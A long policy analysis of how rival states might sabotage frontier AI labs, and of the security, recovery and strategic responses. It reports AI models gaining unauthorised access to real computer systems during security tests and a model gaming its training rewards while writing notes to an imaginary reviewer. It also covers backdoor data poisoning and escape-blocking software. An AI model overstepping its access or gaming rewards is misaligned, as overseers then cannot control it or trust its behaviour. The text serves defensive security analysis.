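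An analysis by Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did much to weaken the case for attacking China's nuclear programme. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much, since America would remain vastly stronger and China would be afraid to use it. An attack might also miss undiscovered facilities, and at best it would delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked strike. China tested one the next month.

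The worry about missed facilities was justified. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so bombing the suspected plutonium site would not have prevented the test. These documents contain almost every consideration in the AI debate, including whether second place (here, a lost monopoly) was tolerable, whether the attacker could see the programme, and how long the victim would take to rebuild. Deciding that the danger was bearable was enough to make American officials lose interest in the rest of the plan.

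### Leaders did most of the attacking

In three of these four cases, the state that attacked or considered attacking already had nuclear weapons and the target did not. Israel has never confirmed its arsenal, but most historians think it had one well before 1981. These states were trying to preserve a lead, which supports Burdette and Demelash's view that a state with a monopoly is more likely to attack than one that is behind. Only the Allies in Norway thought they might be behind, so the nuclear record is weak evidence that falling behind makes a state attack.

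Most nuclear programmes never suffered a military attack, so a list of famous raids wrongly makes attack look like the usual response to a rival's programme. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and no rival air force bombed the nuclear facilities of any of them before it had built its first bomb. Britain, France, India, Pakistan and North Korea all built theirs without such an attack, as did the Soviet Union while the United States had a monopoly.

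The effects of the attacks are also harder to judge because governments choose their targets. They presumably attack when they think they have a good chance of success, so the programmes they chose would be easier to delay than the average one. They also attack the rivals that frighten them most. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a programme if they had already fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. A state with such enemies has its own reasons to want a bomb, so Iraq and Iran might have redoubled their efforts even if nobody had attacked them.

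### Copying American models and designs

In AI, the public accusations against lagging states and their companies are mostly about copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large distillation campaigns against its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within a day. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month. In April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, a charge Beijing rejects.

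Outsiders cannot check these figures, because only the labs hold the logs. Anthropic competes with the three companies and supports tighter export controls on China, so it gains if people believe the accusation. Still, distillation is cheap and many developers use it legitimately on their own models, so it would be surprising if nobody had tried it on the leading labs' models. It is less clear how far the Chinese state was involved, since the companies named had an ordinary commercial motive.

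In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he took thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models, copying them to a personal account between 2022 and 2023. While still at Google, he founded a company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

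American law defines economic espionage as theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a talent programme backed by the Shanghai government, in which he wrote of helping China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The verdict establishes what he did and whom he expected to benefit, but not that Chinese intelligence recruited or directed him.

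Neither distillation nor Ding's theft damaged anything. Ding had the kind of access a saboteur would want, but as far as the charges show, he used it only to take documents. One would expect this of people who think copying a rival's work helps them more than delaying the rival. A company that distils Claude also needs Claude to keep working.

### Slowing the supply of a material

China has put more visible pressure on the supplies that AI data centres need. In February 2025, as its tariff dispute with Washington grew, it began requiring export licences for indium phosphide, a compound used in the chips that send data through optical fibres as light. Large AI data centres increasingly connect their chips with light because copper wires can't easily carry so much data. The licensing order, Announcement No. 10, also covers related chemicals and production technologies, according to *The Material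 Crunch* (Zhou, 2026).

*China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026), a Reuters report, describes how a Chinese export licensing rule led to a shortage. China mines and refines about 70 per cent of the world's indium. AXT, the second-largest maker of indium phosphide wafers, which are used to make chips for AI data centres, produces most of its wafers in China. Its Chinese subsidiary received its first export permits only in June 2025 and still had a large backlog a year later. The average price of a six-inch wafer rose by 250 per cent to $5,000, which implies a price of about $1,400 before the controls.

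Buyers cannot easily find other suppliers, because AXT and the Japanese company Sumitomo Electric together make almost 80 per cent of the wafers and a new plant takes two to three years to start production. Jim Anderson, chief executive of the American chipmaker Coherent, travelled to Beijing with Donald Trump's delegation in May 2026, partly to raise the problem.

Han (2026) reports in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* that China began approving a new batch of exports late that month, but suppliers expected only limited relief. In June, some foreign buyers of indium metal, which is not on the control list, also noticed closer checks by Chinese customs. Reuters reports in *China tightens indium metal's export scrutiny as AI demand increases* that one North American buyer used to get approvals the same day but now waited several days, though Reuters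 had not identified any blocked shipments.

This is the sort of slow delivery that Harris and Harris predicted for transformers, except that Beijing announced the rule openly. Licensing suits a state that wants to hold back a rival because it is legal, officials can tighten or relax it from month to month, and the victim can retaliate only through trade. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group told Chen and Mo that Beijing was developing a "materials chokepoint" toolkit.

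There is less evidence that China meant to slow American AI. It has used similar controls on rare earths in tariff disputes, which suggests it wants leverage in negotiations. The United States had also restricted China's access to advanced chips years earlier, so both countries already limit each other's supplies. No one has published an estimate of how many months the controls have delayed an American lab. Some of the shortage would exist without them, because demand is growing so fast that the optical chipmaker Lumentum has sold out through 2028 despite quadrupling its output.

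### Influence operations and local opposition

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users, probably in China, had been writing social media posts against American data centres. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The users prompted ChatGPT in simplified Chinese for short English comments and cartoons in which they posed as ordinary Americans. Their main complaint was that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills.

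OpenAI thinks the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. They also used ChatGPT to gather information on Chinese dissidents abroad and to ask for insults to post about them, which a company competing with American data centres would have no obvious reason to do. OpenAI infers from this mix of targets that the work served the Chinese government's priorities, but does not claim to have found an order from Beijing.

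Most of the campaign's posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI put it in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. A second group of accounts attacked American tariffs and technology policy. It seems to have belonged to a network that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI found no sign that popular accounts had repeated that claim.

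Opposition to data centres in the United States is real and much larger than the Chinese accounts' campaign. In *OpenAI acusa chineses de usarem ChatGPT para alimentar resistências a data centers* ("OpenAI accuses Chinese of using ChatGPT to feed resistance to data centres"), the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco reports that the research firm Data Center Watch counted dozens of projects that local opponents blocked or delayed in 2025, with a potential value of more than $150 billion. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans would oppose a data centre near them than a nuclear power plant. The Chinese accounts took some of their material from this debate and linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices.

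Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such campaigns, told journalists that the operation had not created the debate. A week before OpenAI published its findings, some Republicans in Congress had asked the government to investigate foreign campaigns against AI infrastructure. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign influence online, looked for a coordinated Chinese effort and told NPR, "We haven't found much." Global Times' *OpenAI's China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence* quotes him to support the Chinese reply that OpenAI wants a foreign scapegoat for America's strained power grid.

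That reply goes too far, since weak results do not show that nobody tried. OpenAI has an interest in the matter because local opposition threatens data centres it needs, but it published details that make its discovery look unimportant. The evidence points to a small Chinese attempt to exploit the dispute, with no measurable delay to any data centre. A politician who blames China for a particular town's objections would need evidence about that town.

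### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

The most destructive attacks on data centres so far came in a war. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power to companies and governments. Another drone damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, when it came down nearby. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

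AWS divides each region into separate zones with their own power and cooling, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which disrupted several large banks, payment firms, and a ride-hailing and delivery company. The sites suffered structural damage and lost power, and water from the fire-fighting did further damage.

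Repairs have taken far longer than they would after an ordinary outage. At the end of April, 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted and Amazon expected recovery to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). A second zone in Bahrain also failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS admitted that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

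This supports the guess of "six months at least" that a head of security gave Harris and Harris for a strike on a different site. The test is imperfect because Amazon had to work in a region still under attack and may not have wanted to rebuild quickly there. Most customers had also moved their work elsewhere before the losses became permanent. A lab with spare computing power in another country could do the same if it had copied its checkpoints.

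The Fars news agency, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, said Iran had targeted Amazon's data centre in Bahrain to identify the role of such centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American armed forces use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing. An American contractor told DefenseScoop that the government keeps its more sensitive work in facilities inside the United States.

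Iran later made further claims and threats, some of them doubtful. On 2 April the Guards said they had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain, but IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* describes this claim as impossible to verify independently. A later claim that cruise missiles had destroyed an Amazon site in Bahrain also had no independent confirmation, according to it-daily's *Renewed Attack*.

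A threat in early April came closer to a frontier lab. Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a spokesman for the Guards, named the Stargate campus that OpenAI is developing with partners in Abu Dhabi as a possible target. But *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) reports that he made the threat conditional on American attacks on Iranian power plants. He said nothing about stopping OpenAI from building a particular model.

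These were wartime attacks on an enemy's infrastructure and on countries that host its bases, not an attempt by a lagging power to stop a frontier lab from pulling ahead. Iran is not a serious competitor in frontier AI, and it was already being bombed when it chose its targets, so it did not have the usual fear of starting a war. The main lesson for AI is that data centres are physically vulnerable. Cheap drones can disable large ones for months, and an attacker that hits several sites at once can defeat a design meant to survive the loss of one.

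The strikes have also done little to discourage new construction. By late October, work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had continued without any broad stoppage, despite higher insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The Emirates were considering spreading their largest planned campus over several places to make it harder to destroy. This is slight evidence against the hope that threatening data centres will make their owners hold back.

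### No confirmed sabotage of a frontier lab

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state sabotaging a frontier lab. OpenAI's agents carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, which at first could have been mistaken for a foreign operation. The other cases involve copying, trade restrictions, propaganda or war.

How much this absence shows depends on the kind of sabotage. A missile strike on an American training site would be impossible to hide, so the lack of news reports means none has happened. Covert damage to a training run could go unreported, because the attacker would want it to look like bad luck and a lab that suspected sabotage might keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. Iran ran its centrifuges for months without knowing about Stuxnet, and in 2013 researchers at the security company Symantec identified an earlier version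 that had existed by 2007.

Suppose someone thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a frontier lab would have been covertly attacked by now, and a 25 per cent chance that such an attack would have become public (both numbers are invented). Hearing of no attack should lower their first estimate only to about 16 per cent. If they thought an attack had a 95 per cent chance of becoming public, it should lower that estimate to about 1 per cent.

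The absence of reported sabotage is also weak evidence about what a lagging power would do later, since no lab has yet come close enough to superintelligence to force a rival state to decide whether to sabotage it. The record does count against the simpler prediction that a state will start sabotaging its rival's labs as soon as it is some months behind. Chinese researchers have said for at least a year that they trail the Americans, and the publicly known response has been to copy, build and restrict a few exports.

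## What the threat of sabotage requires of frontier labs

A lab that expects sabotage has to protect the integrity and availability of its work, as well as the confidentiality that theft threatens. In security engineering, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read or take an asset. Integrity means that nobody has changed it without permission, so a model is still the one the lab meant to train. Availability means that the lab can train and run the model when it wants to.

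A lab can be strong on confidentiality but weak on integrity and availability. Suppose a lab keeps its weights in one guarded building, on a network with no internet connection. The only link out of that network carries one megabyte per second, so a thief who got in would need about 23 days to send out a two-terabyte model. But the lab trains on web pages that nobody has checked, so a saboteur could plant a backdoor through those pages without entering the network. The building also gets its power through a single transformer, and destroying it could stop all training for months.

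### The security levels and what they leave out

Most discussion of lab security uses the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacks the system should usually stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, backup tools |
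| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, eight layers |

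SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. A government that thought a lab was about to hand its rival a decisive advantage would presumably give top priority to attacking that lab, so SL5 is the relevant level for the kind of attack Hendrycks and colleagues predict.

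RAND based the levels largely on interviews with 32 experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The scale covers only the theft of weights, and RAND deliberately left out integrity and availability. Some SL5 measures might help a saboteur. For instance, SL5 requires that lost encryption keys be unrecoverable, so an insider who destroyed the keys could make the weights permanently unreadable. It also prohibits engineers from connecting outside equipment to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

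Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted detailed requirements for the top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from frontier labs. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, plus access that a state has built up over decades. They aim to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, because they think states have strong reasons to acquire a rival's most advanced AI or to stop the rival from having it. But this first version covers only measures that labs must plan years ahead, and has no section on contingency planning, the part of the underlying US government standard that deals with backups and alternative sites.

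Other recent work also concentrates on secrecy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack the research ideas behind a model, some of which a spy could pick up in a short conversation, and proposes five levels of protection for them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which compares existing standards, does list sabotage and poisoning during training as threats alongside theft.

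No frontier lab publishes its security level. According to *Security*, a May 2025 talk, labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, a practice they would probably scale back. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that most frontier companies remain vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. If capable criminals can get in, those companies fall short of SL3. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres now under construction are not on track to resist advanced states.

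### Staff, data and records

An insider with access to a model can damage it as well as steal it. One safeguard is two-person control, under which a sensitive command works only if two authorised people approve it. Each might hold half of a cryptographic key, for example. If one employee in 100 secretly worked for a rival and the lab paired people at random, only about one pair in 10,000 would be two saboteurs. The risk would be higher if a saboteur could choose a partner, which is a reason to rotate the pairs.

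Thiergart and colleagues emphasise two-person control for operations on the most sensitive weights, and would require two people with clearance in the secure areas at all times. They let each lab decide which other commands need a second approval. A lab worried about sabotage would have to include changes to training code and data, because a saboteur could corrupt these without touching the weights.

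Vetting reduces the number of saboteurs a lab employs. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting jobs into five levels of sensitivity, interviewing candidates and their referees for the top two, and repeating the checks every 13 to 18 months. They doubt that private vetting is enough, because a company can use only the sources the law lets it access. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely an employer can monitor its staff.

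A lab needs records of where each item of its training data came from and who has handled it. If the lab discovers a bad source, it can use the records to find every model trained on data from that source. To keep poisoned data out in the first place, Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a physically separate area until software has screened it, and have people review what the software flags. The lab would also record which version of the software screened each item, so that it could screen the data again when the software improves.

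They admit that the best screening available can't stop a sophisticated attacker. An attacker can also make up for a filter by planting more poisoned documents. If 250 are enough for a backdoor, as in the experiments described earlier, and a filter removes 90 per cent of those planted, the attacker has to plant 2,500.

Anthropic has had trouble catching even accidental flaws in its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards for success. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A saboteur's flaws would be harder to catch because the saboteur would take more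 trouble to hide them.

A tamper-evident log shows whether anyone has edited it, usually because each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the entry before. If an intruder deleted a line, the fingerprint in the next entry would no longer match the entry before it. The log helps a lab distinguish an attack from an accident, though it doesn't prevent sabotage. It also helps the lab work out when the damage began, which determines how much training it must repeat.

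But logs are useful only if somebody reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office notes that the earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts of the tests only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Before that, it had reviewed just a sample of most transcripts, after the tests were over.

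Checkpoints help a lab recover from sabotage only if the attacker couldn't alter them too. *Red Kraken*, a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies about a cyber exercise it ran, recommends keeping backups that nobody can change and rehearsing the restoration of an earlier model. In February 2026, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint after a model in training began to game its rewards. The company lost only three days of training because it noticed the model writing odd notes to an imaginary reviewer. Sabotage didn't cause the problem, but a lab would recover from some kinds of sabotage in the same way.

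### Checking the model and the machines

To check for tampering with its machines, a lab could repeat the whole training run on different ones, but this would roughly double the cost of computing. Repeating random parts of the run would be cheaper. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, a saboteur has corrupted ten of them, and repeating a corrupted segment always reveals the corruption. If the lab repeats 5 per cent of the segments, it has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one corrupted segment. If it repeats 20 per cent, the chance is about 89 per cent. Neither a full nor a partial repeat would reveal poisoned data, because it would use the same data.

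Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a running model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, according to the October 2026 update of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. The check would reveal if someone had swapped or altered the weights after training, but not if training itself had produced the wrong weights. While developing the prototype, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal traffic to and from models, which has already caught one rare, harmless fault.

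Independent evaluators can look for flaws that a lab's own staff have missed, or that a saboteur on the staff has concealed. Anthropic has committed to embedding such evaluators, with deeper access than outsiders usually get. But after the July incidents, Anthropic said its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. A well-made backdoor would probably be even harder to find.

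Labs also need to check the chips and their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. An attacker who can change the firmware can switch off most of the chip's other protections. Thiergart and colleagues would have each chip reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, and prove what it is running before it exchanges data with another chip. Labs would test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. Manufacturers have to design these firmware protections into the chips years ahead, so a lab cannot add them in a crisis. IAPS warns that an attacker could also tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, which no check on the chips would reveal.

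### Spare sites, backup power and physical protection

A lab with spare chips at a second data centre can resume training there from a copied checkpoint if it loses the first. Until then, the spare chips can serve customers or run small experiments. The lab would give up that work to continue its main training run.

Spreading work over several sites conflicts with one of the strongest protections against theft. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each system with direct access to the most sensitive weights inside a single building and cap how fast data can leave it. Staff would have to carry anything too large for that cap to other buildings on encrypted drives. They concede that this might rule out training one model across several sites. A lab that trained in one place for this reason would be easier to stop, but it could limit the loss by sending a checkpoint to a second site every day.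 If that site had enough chips, an attack on the first would set training back by about a day, plus the time needed to restart.

Generators, spare cooling equipment and a spare transformer shorten the stoppage after an attack on the machinery outside the building. The draft SL5 standard leaves much of this unsettled, including whether secure areas may share power, cooling and fire suppression, and how to provide backups for encryption devices that cut the connection when they fail. Cutting the connection keeps the data secret, but it also lets an attacker stop the work by breaking the device.

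Guards, alarms and entrances with two interlocking doors protect a site against both thieves and saboteurs, but they would not stop a missile. Thiergart and colleagues say that the exact building rules should depend on whether a lab is mainly worried about theft or also about sabotage. Security features are usually cheaper to include in the design of a data centre than to add later, according to IAPS, so labs are making many of these choices now. Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres to its roadmap in October 2026, as it began to build more of its own.

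### The cost in research speed

Labs rarely publish what they give up for security, and Anthropic has given the most detail. In April 2026 it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused work on most new features. Most teams had finished by early summer. If the average engineer spent two months on this, the engineers alone contributed about 25 person-years of work. After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

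An isolated network would probably slow researchers down more, because they could no longer move code and data freely. Anthropic built prototype environments to find out how much productivity it would lose, but its roadmap gives no figure. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

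Suppose, using invented numbers, that strong security slows a lab's research by 10 per cent, and so loses it 1.2 months a year. If a successful attack would set the lab back six months, the security measures save time on average only if they lower the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 20 percentage points. A lab that puts the chance at 5 per cent would therefore reject them. But this calculation leaves out theft and hidden flaws, which the same measures also make less likely. A hidden flaw such as a backdoor in a military system could do far more harm than a six-month delay.

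The lab would not bear most of that harm itself. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who also worked on the 2024 RAND study, gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors for use in a future war, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. Nevo adds that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind competitors that don't. A lab that is delayed, however, loses customers and its lead. Labs therefore have a stronger commercial reason to protect availability than to look for well-hidden backdoors.

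Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 now and deploying them only if they become necessary. The SL5 Task Force similarly wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This avoids much of the cost in the meantime, but six months could be too long if AI had already begun to speed up its own development, so a lab would have to decide before the danger was obvious.

### What the labs have promised

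Anthropic makes its firmest promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it only recommends to the whole industry. One of the unconditional commitments is to keep at least its "ASL-3" protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the security measures in these protections aim to stop most attackers from stealing the models' weights. The policy's threshold for "high-stakes sabotage" refers to sabotage by Anthropic's own models, not by a foreign state.

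Anthropic's roadmap covers sabotage by outsiders, since the stated purpose of the company's security work is to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models". The company may change its goals, but by 1 January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete most of a list of improvements that would make its weights and training harder to compromise. Yet Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so it might have a model worth sabotaging before it finishes the improvements. It also says it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

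Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised less in the 2025 frameworks that Nevo examined. DeepMind planned SL2 security for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Nevo found no commitment to concrete security measures in OpenAI's framework, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was arguing for a government programme and so had reason to stress the gaps. Both companies have also had time to revise their frameworks since.

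All three companies tied these protections to the harm someone could do by misusing the model. This makes sense for theft, because a stolen model is more dangerous if it can help make a weapon. But it is a poor guide to the risk of sabotage, because a rival that feared falling behind would attack whichever lab was about to pull ahead, even if that lab's model could not help terrorists.

The changes Anthropic made after the July incidents were mainly meant to contain its own models. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and added software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to keep the tests off the internet by default and monitor them continuously. Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against a misbehaving model overlap substantially with those against a state. Anthropic had already made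 some changes in the spring that would help with both, such as reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to the weights. That leaves an intruder fewer accounts to hijack, whether to copy a model or damage it.

### What only a government can do

A company can check its staff, data and machines, keep spares, and rehearse recovering from an attack. But it cannot intercept a foreign government's communications to learn of a coming attack, or shoot down a drone. Its logs may help identify the attacker, but only a government can decide how severely to retaliate.

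Intelligence agencies could give labs some warning. Nevo proposes that American agencies report regularly on threats to steal, modify or sabotage AI systems, and that more lab employees get the security clearances needed to read the reports. The agencies would also need information from the labs. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. A company that knows only about its own breach may not be able to tell whether the breach is part of a wider campaign.

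Nevo also proposes that the National Security Agency, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers lack. The most expensive proposal, at tens of billions of dollars, is for government-owned data centres at SL5 that private companies would help operate. The first small versions would run models but not do their main training, so they could protect a finished model in an emergency but not the training run, which a saboteur would probably prefer to attack.

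The American government does not formally class the data centre industry as critical infrastructure. The American Security Project points out that this classification triggers federal coordination on security. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) go well beyond this and propose that Washington put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race, by making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Labs could do much of the work on resilience, but only the government could prepare to counter those forces.

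### Whether a private lab can withstand a state

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Others thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, which is good evidence for the pessimists. RAND adds that a state that has already built hacking tools can use them on one more target with few extra resources, so a lab may gain little by increasing the resources an attack requires.

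This objection is stronger for theft than for sabotage. A thief has to succeed only once, because the lab can't take back a copied model, whereas a saboteur has to cause a delay that lasts. Suppose an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of getting in and would then set the lab back six months, an average delay of 4.8 months. If the lab halves the chance of a break-in, the average falls to 2.4 months. If it instead learns to recover in two weeks, the average falls to about 0.4 months, even though a break-in is as likely as before. A government that expected to gain less than two weeks would have much less reason to risk retaliation.

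A lab can't recover from damage it never notices, so even with good recovery it still needs the logs, repeat runs and evaluations. An attacker may also switch to a weaker target. In the CSIS exercise, which imagined a crisis over Taiwan, members of Congress defended American transport against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations. The agent first attacked ports. As the defenders strengthened the main transport hubs, it moved on to the software that schedules cargo, and then to the data behind that software. Its attacks were aimed more at gaining time than at doing permanent damage. One game with an artificial opponent is weak evidence about Beijing, but if a lab could restore a training run in two weeks and would need two years to replace a transformer, it should expect an attack on the transformer.

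## Whether stronger security calms a rival or alarms it

Protecting a lab doesn't settle how dangerous a lagging power will be, because an attacker who gives up on sabotaging a training run could attack the data centre's electrical transformer instead. The leading state also has to consider how its rival will interpret the new defences. The rival might conclude that sabotage would be a waste of effort, or that the leader is preparing to do something its rivals would want to stop. Writers on AI strategy disagree about which is more likely. Some would leave the AI industry exposed, some would strengthen its defences, and others would give up the bid for a lead that makes it worth attacking.

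### Leaving data centres exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues would leave large data centres exposed to attack. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Both countries were safer if both stayed vulnerable, because a country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might dare to strike first, expecting to survive the retaliation. Fearing this, its rival might build more missiles or attack before the defence was ready.

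Under MAIM, a fortified data centre would cause the same problem as a missile defence, because a state whose project nobody can disable is free to pursue a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree formally not to fortify their data centres. They think even a rumour of fortification could frighten a rival, though they doubt fortification would work. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it and later adding many more chips would be difficult. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

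Iran's experience supports the view that stronger security can alarm a rival. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and Western governments took this as a sign that it wanted a bomb. American aircraft bombed the plant in June 2025 despite this protection.

The paper's advice to build data centres far from cities also comes from the Cold War, when the superpowers placed missile silos away from large populations. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people, and the victim might find it easier to limit its response. But by the earlier test, sabotage is worthwhile if s × p × L > c + d × R, so a milder response (a smaller R) makes an attack more attractive. A data centre in a city has some protection because bombing the city would cause outrage. Remote siting probably makes a strike less disastrous but more likely, and the paper does not estimate which effect is larger.

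The paper's precedent for inspections is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. Data centres are harder to inspect, because anyone who studied the code closely enough to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one would also learn the lab's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector that would read the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models, though they admit that this is speculative. They also mention joint off-switches that would let several states halt a project together.

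This advice is in tension with the same paper's recommendation that states protect model weights from terrorists and small hostile states. To follow both, a lab would have to keep those attackers out while remaining vulnerable to Chinese intelligence, which means stopping at about SL3 on RAND's scale. Stopping there on purpose would be difficult, because fixing software to keep out criminals also closes some of the holes a state would have used. Labs also need many of the same defences to contain their own models.

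### Riding out an attack

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also draws on the Cold War but leads to nearly the opposite advice. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. A country whose missiles would survive a first strike doesn't have to launch them at the first alarming radar signal, and its enemy gains little by striking. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a 1990 joint statement in which Washington and Moscow gave priority to "highly survivable systems" for this reason.

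The superpowers could follow both lessons because they protected their missiles and left their cities exposed. It is less clear whether a data centre is more like a city or a missile silo. If it is like a city, leaving it exposed gives the leading country a reason for restraint. If it is like a silo, protecting it removes a rival's reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a fortified data centre would instead work like a missile defence and let its owner escape retaliation altogether. One data centre could resemble all three, since it might serve banks and run military software on the same day, then train a superintelligence a year later.

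AGI Rideout combines a more resilient AI industry with ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Frelinger and Mueller want it to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

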